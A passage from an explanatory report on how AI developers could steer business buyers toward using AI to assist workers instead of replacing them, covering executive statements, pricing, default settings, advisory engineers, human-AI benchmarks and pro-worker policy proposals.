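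All the companies in *Working with AI* use Claude, and many also use other AI tools. The figures on hiring and benefits group the companies by what they did with AI. They don't distinguish a company with chat subscriptions for its lawyers from one that runs an agent through the API.

A few interviewees mentioned what they were paying for. An engineering manager at a health company described buying capacity as tokens instead of hiring as many people. The chief operating officer of a start-up spent 90 percent of the operating budget on tokens and 10 percent on staff, believing that AI could automate nearly all back-office work. Both compared the cost of AI with the cost of people, as sellers of digital labor hope buyers will. But the chief operating officer decided not to hire because of what the AI could do, and that reason would still have applied if Anthropic had charged a flat fee.

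## What developers have tried in order to steer buyers, and what limits them

Buyers mostly decide for themselves what to do with the labor AI saves, but a few developers have said they might influence that decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the clearest statement in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that businesses often choose between "cost savings", meaning the same work with fewer people, and "innovation", meaning more work with the same number. Large companies are inefficient at introducing AI, so their early choices can shape later ones. Amodei thought this left AI companies "some room to steer companies towards innovation when possible".

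Amodei's claim is modest, since he also wrote that the market will produce both results, that any competitive AI company must serve some of both, and that steering may only buy time. He said Anthropic was "actively thinking about" steering buyers, but the essay announced no product, price or target. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but reads the essay as partly marketing.

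In May, Amodei said the same choice was the customer's, and that doing more with the same resources "requires creativity". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei also endorsed retraining and some form of wage support, but mentions no change Anthropic would make to its own products. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says Claude Code transformed programming* quotes a speaker at an Anthropic event who said a team of 11 was working "like a team many times its size". A manager could take that as a reason to attempt more work or to limit the next team to 11 people.

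Doing more with the same number of people also protects fewer jobs than it seems to, because a company that grows this way doesn't hire the extra staff it would otherwise need. Steering buyers toward innovation would therefore help people who already have jobs more than people looking for their first one.

### What other developers have announced

OpenAI published a 13-page paper of policy ideas in April 2026. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* reports that it called for giving workers a formal voice in how employers use AI, and for turning efficiency gains into higher wages and perhaps shorter workweeks. These ideas mostly need action from governments and employers. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes them as "exploratory" and offers research grants and API credits to people who develop them further,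 but makes no promise about how the company will design or price its own products. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, reports that critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

Microsoft promised that Copilot users would always be in control. That promise did apply to a product, but it covered who decides whether to accept a suggestion, so an employer can keep it no matter how many workers it employs.

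Some newer companies say they are building for collaboration from the start. One of them, Humans&, raised $480 million at a valuation of about $4.48 billion before it had a public product, according to *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers* (Johnivan, 2026). The funding shows that investors are interested in the idea, but not whether employers will buy it.

Thinking Machines, a start-up led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, argues in *Interaction Models* that people get pushed out of work they could improve because "the interface has no room for them". An ordinary chat model waits for the user to finish, then takes in nothing new while it answers. Thinking Machines trained a model that processes sound, video and text in 200-millisecond slices, so it can listen while it talks and interrupt when it notices a mistake. A second model works on longer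 tasks in the background.

The new model scored 77.8 on a test of how models handle interruptions and background speech, while the best competitor the company listed scored 54.3. The test doesn't measure whether people keep more of their work when they use the model. A model that handles interruptions well would also suit a company that wanted to replace its phone staff.

The model was only a research preview when Thinking Machines announced it. DeepLearning.AI's *Built-in conversational interactivity* says the company planned a wider release later in 2026 and had not disclosed a price.

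### Defaults, prices and sales pay

A developer that wanted to favor assistance could, for example, make its agent stop for approval by default. If the support firm's employees work 160 hours a month, they spend about 16 minutes on a case. If approving each of the agent's 30,000 resolutions took one minute, the checks would take 500 hours a month, or the work of about three people. At five minutes each, they would require nearly 16 people and cost about $64,000 a month, and the firm would have a strong reason to switch the setting off. Approval steps that a buyer will tolerate probably don't preserve many jobs.

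An agent could instead stop to ask for knowledge it lacks. Almost anyone can click "approve", but an agent that asks how to treat a partial payment needs an accountant to answer. The developer would have to keep such questions useful, because buyers will look for a way around an agent that asks what it could have worked out alone.

Developers could also set prices that reward assistance. Under the $0.99 outcome price, each employee the agent replaces adds $494 a month to the seller's revenue. To earn the same from an employee who stays and closes 690 cases with the copilot's help, the seller could charge about 72 cents per assisted case. That would remove the seller's reason to prefer replacement, but not the buyer's. The 90 extra cases each employee closes with the copilot are worth about $615 a month to the buyer, so the buyer would gain roughly $121 per employee after paying the fee, compared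 with the $3,506 it saves by replacing the employee with the agent.

The same gap makes sales commissions hard to rebalance. Suppose a salesperson earns 10 percent of a contract's first-year value. The copilot for 100 people brings in $60,000 a year and a commission of $6,000, while the agent brings in $356,400 and a commission of $35,640. To match the agent's commission, the seller would have to pay the salesperson 59 percent of the copilot's first-year revenue. The seller could instead pay a bonus when a customer finds new work for its staff, but the customer would have to share staffing plans that software vendors don't normally see.

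### Advice from the developer's own engineers

Advising customers on how to deploy AI is closest to what Amodei described, and developers already have staff who could do it. OpenAI and Anthropic both send engineers into customers' businesses to write software and deal with internal politics. iTiger's *Artificial Intelligencer-The secret weapon in enterprise AI* cites a LinkedIn report that demand for these "forward-deployed engineers" and similar roles grew 42-fold between 2023 and 2025, though there were only about 9,000 such jobs worldwide.

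An engineer who helps choose a customer's first project can influence what the customer measures and whom it trains. In an MIT Sloan article, the economist Simon Johnson calls replacing people "the path of least resistance" because it requires little imagination from managers. The article suggests asking at the start whether a system will let employees do something more valuable than before, and whether it makes their judgment more useful or less necessary. The construction company whose agent took over the morning phone calls would pass this test.

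Advice like this works only when a customer has valuable work that nobody is doing, so it would have less effect in a support department with a fixed number of cases. Developers could test it by randomly assigning customers to engineers trained to look for new work or to engineers following the usual approach, then comparing the two groups' hiring a year later. This would be easier than testing a product change, because the developer could sell both groups the same software at the same price.

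### Tests that score people and AI together

Developers compete on benchmarks, so a different kind of benchmark might lead them to build different products. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that comparing AI working alone with people working alone steers research toward replacing people. They want developers to also report how well people perform with a new model. They would keep testing AI alone for quick screening, then test it with simulated people, and save real participants mainly for systems close to release.

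A proposed first test would use real software issues from public projects and compare four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, a person and AI working at the same time, and a person and AI working at different times. Researchers would record the number of issues resolved in each condition, the time taken, and whether people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also test participants without AI before and after the work to see whether the participants had learned anything.

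With invented results for two tools, the table shows what such a test could add.

| Issues resolved out of 100 in the same time | Person alone | AI alone | Person and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 40 | 60 | 85 |
| Tool B | 40 | 80 | 82 |

Tool B would rank first on a benchmark that tests each tool alone, and Tool A would rank first on one that tests each tool with a person. Removing the person would mean 25 fewer resolved issues with Tool A but only 2 fewer with Tool B, so a buyer using Tool A has more reason to keep someone in the job. With either tool, though, one person resolves about twice as many issues as before, so an employer with a fixed number of issues could halve its team.

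Tests with people are also slow and expensive, and the results depend on participants' skill at working with AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share platforms and use simulated participants for early versions, but concede that simulations probably understate fatigue, bias and the variety of real users. The harder problem is that buyers who want to cut staff would still look at the solo score. Kulveit and colleagues base their case on the influence of past benchmarks and don't test whether a new one would change what companies sell.

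### Rivals, APIs and large customers

A developer that declined to sell an agent could lose the customer to a competitor that sells one. No discount on the copilot would persuade the support firm to give up the agent, because even a free copilot would save the firm only $53,300 a month, less than a third of what the agent saves.

Steering only has to work on buyers who haven't decided whether to replace workers or assist them. In Microsoft's survey of business leaders, more were considering keeping headcount and adding digital labor than were considering cutting staff. A developer may sell more AI to such a company by helping it find new work for its staff, so the developer has no commercial reason to withhold that help. The big developers could go further by agreeing not to sell certain products that replace workers, but such an agreement among competitors could break competition law.

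Buyers can also build what a developer chooses not to sell, as Klarna did with OpenAI's models. Developers have even less control over open-weight models, which buyers can download. Thinking Machines released one, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) explains that organizations can adapt open-weight models with their own data and run them on infrastructure they control. Although Thinking Machines wants interfaces with more room for people, buyers can design any interface for Inkling or use it without one.

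Building software takes effort, and many companies would rather buy it. The law firm that dropped its recruitment dashboard, for example, didn't want to maintain one. This gives developers some influence over ordinary customers, but that influence shrinks as coding agents make software cheaper to build. A single application vendor can also build a replacement on a developer's API and sell it to everyone else.

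Large customers can refuse a developer's price metric. Salesforce's customers pushed for more flexibility and predictable bills, and some got fixed fees for unlimited use. Under a fixed fee, each additional automated case is free, so a developer could no longer steer buyers by charging more for replacement than for assistance. It could still steer them through defaults and advice. Losing the price difference may also matter little, because the support firm's choice between an agent and its staff hardly depended on how it paid for the agent.

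### Whether assistance is a passing stage

The strongest reason to doubt that steering can last comes from Amodei, who expects AI eventually to be able to do everything and describes all his labor-market proposals as ways to buy time. People have often kept their jobs after automation by doing the parts a machine couldn't, but AI companies look for the gaps in each model and train the next one to fill them, often within months. A copilot that needs an expert today may therefore develop into an agent that works without one.

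Amodei offered a more hopeful view in May. He said that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. The support firm could then handle its 60,000 cases with 10 people, and would need all 100 only if it had 600,000 cases. Cheaper legal advice might attract many more clients, but a company's customers are unlikely to have ten times as many problems with their orders. The January argument also applies to the remaining 10 percent, because developers will try to automate that too. Amodei also warned in May that AI's speed could cause "big disruption".

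Delaying full automation can still help workers. If 30 percent of the support firm's staff leave each year, it could shrink from 100 people to 50 in about two years without dismissing anyone. A developer that delayed full automation by that long could turn 50 layoffs into 50 ordinary departures. The delay would not help the people who might have applied for those jobs.

### Policies that would change developers' incentives

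Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that companies underinvest in AI that makes expertise more valuable. *Building pro-worker AI*, a summary of their proposals, says that making AI work well for workers is "not the responsibility of individual firms". But at an event in February 2026, Acemoglu said that government couldn't do it alone and that researchers inside the industry needed different priorities, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026).

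The three economists propose nine policies. The table shows the ones that bear most directly on what developers build.

| Policy | How it could affect developers |
|---|---|
| Set goals for AI in health care and education, where government pays much of the bill | Creates customers for tools that support nurses and teachers |
| Offer research grants and competitive prizes | Pays for assistants that the market doesn't yet reward |
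| Tax labor and investment in software more equally | Reduces what a buyer saves by replacing a worker |
| Enforce antitrust law more strictly | Makes start-ups less dependent on large companies that sell automation |
| Give workers legal ownership of their expertise | Makes it harder to train AI on employees' work in order to replace them |

OpenAI also suggests shifting taxes from labor toward capital, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*. But this would have little effect on whether firms buy a very capable agent. If the support firm's $4,000 per employee includes the US employer payroll tax of 7.65 percent, abolishing the tax would save the firm about $284 a month per employee, far less than the $3,506 it saves with the agent. Lower taxes on labor would matter more where the machine is only slightly cheaper than the person. In the task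 model, this "so-so" automation harms workers most, so the policy could be worthwhile even if it barely slowed adoption of the best agents.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, objects to the whole approach. Its post *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that technology's effects on jobs are too unpredictable to plan, and that designing technology around particular jobs could leave less room for new ones. Spreadsheets led to new careers in financial analysis, and satellite navigation made ride-hailing and delivery apps possible. The post says government planners lack the detailed knowledge to foresee such changes and should first identify what the market gets wrong. It draws on Gans, who calls the nine policies a "laundry list" with no obvious connection to a bias in the market.

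This is a good argument against an official list of approved products. A regulator in 1970 might have classed the cash machine as a threat to tellers. That judgment would have been wrong for decades and then, after 2010, right for a different reason. The argument is weaker against equal taxes or antitrust enforcement, which don't require anyone to predict what a product will do. AEI itself wants government to keep markets competitive. It also expects higher productivity to raise wages eventually, but in the task model automation can raise output while lowering workers' total pay.

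The objection is also weaker where government is the customer, because it can't leave the choice to the market. A public school system that buys AI has to choose between products such as a teaching aid and an automatic tutor. Before signing a large contract, it could try both in different schools and compare what pupils learned and how many teachers each school needed. The trial wouldn't predict teacher employment in ten years, but developers would learn what one large buyer was willing to pay for.
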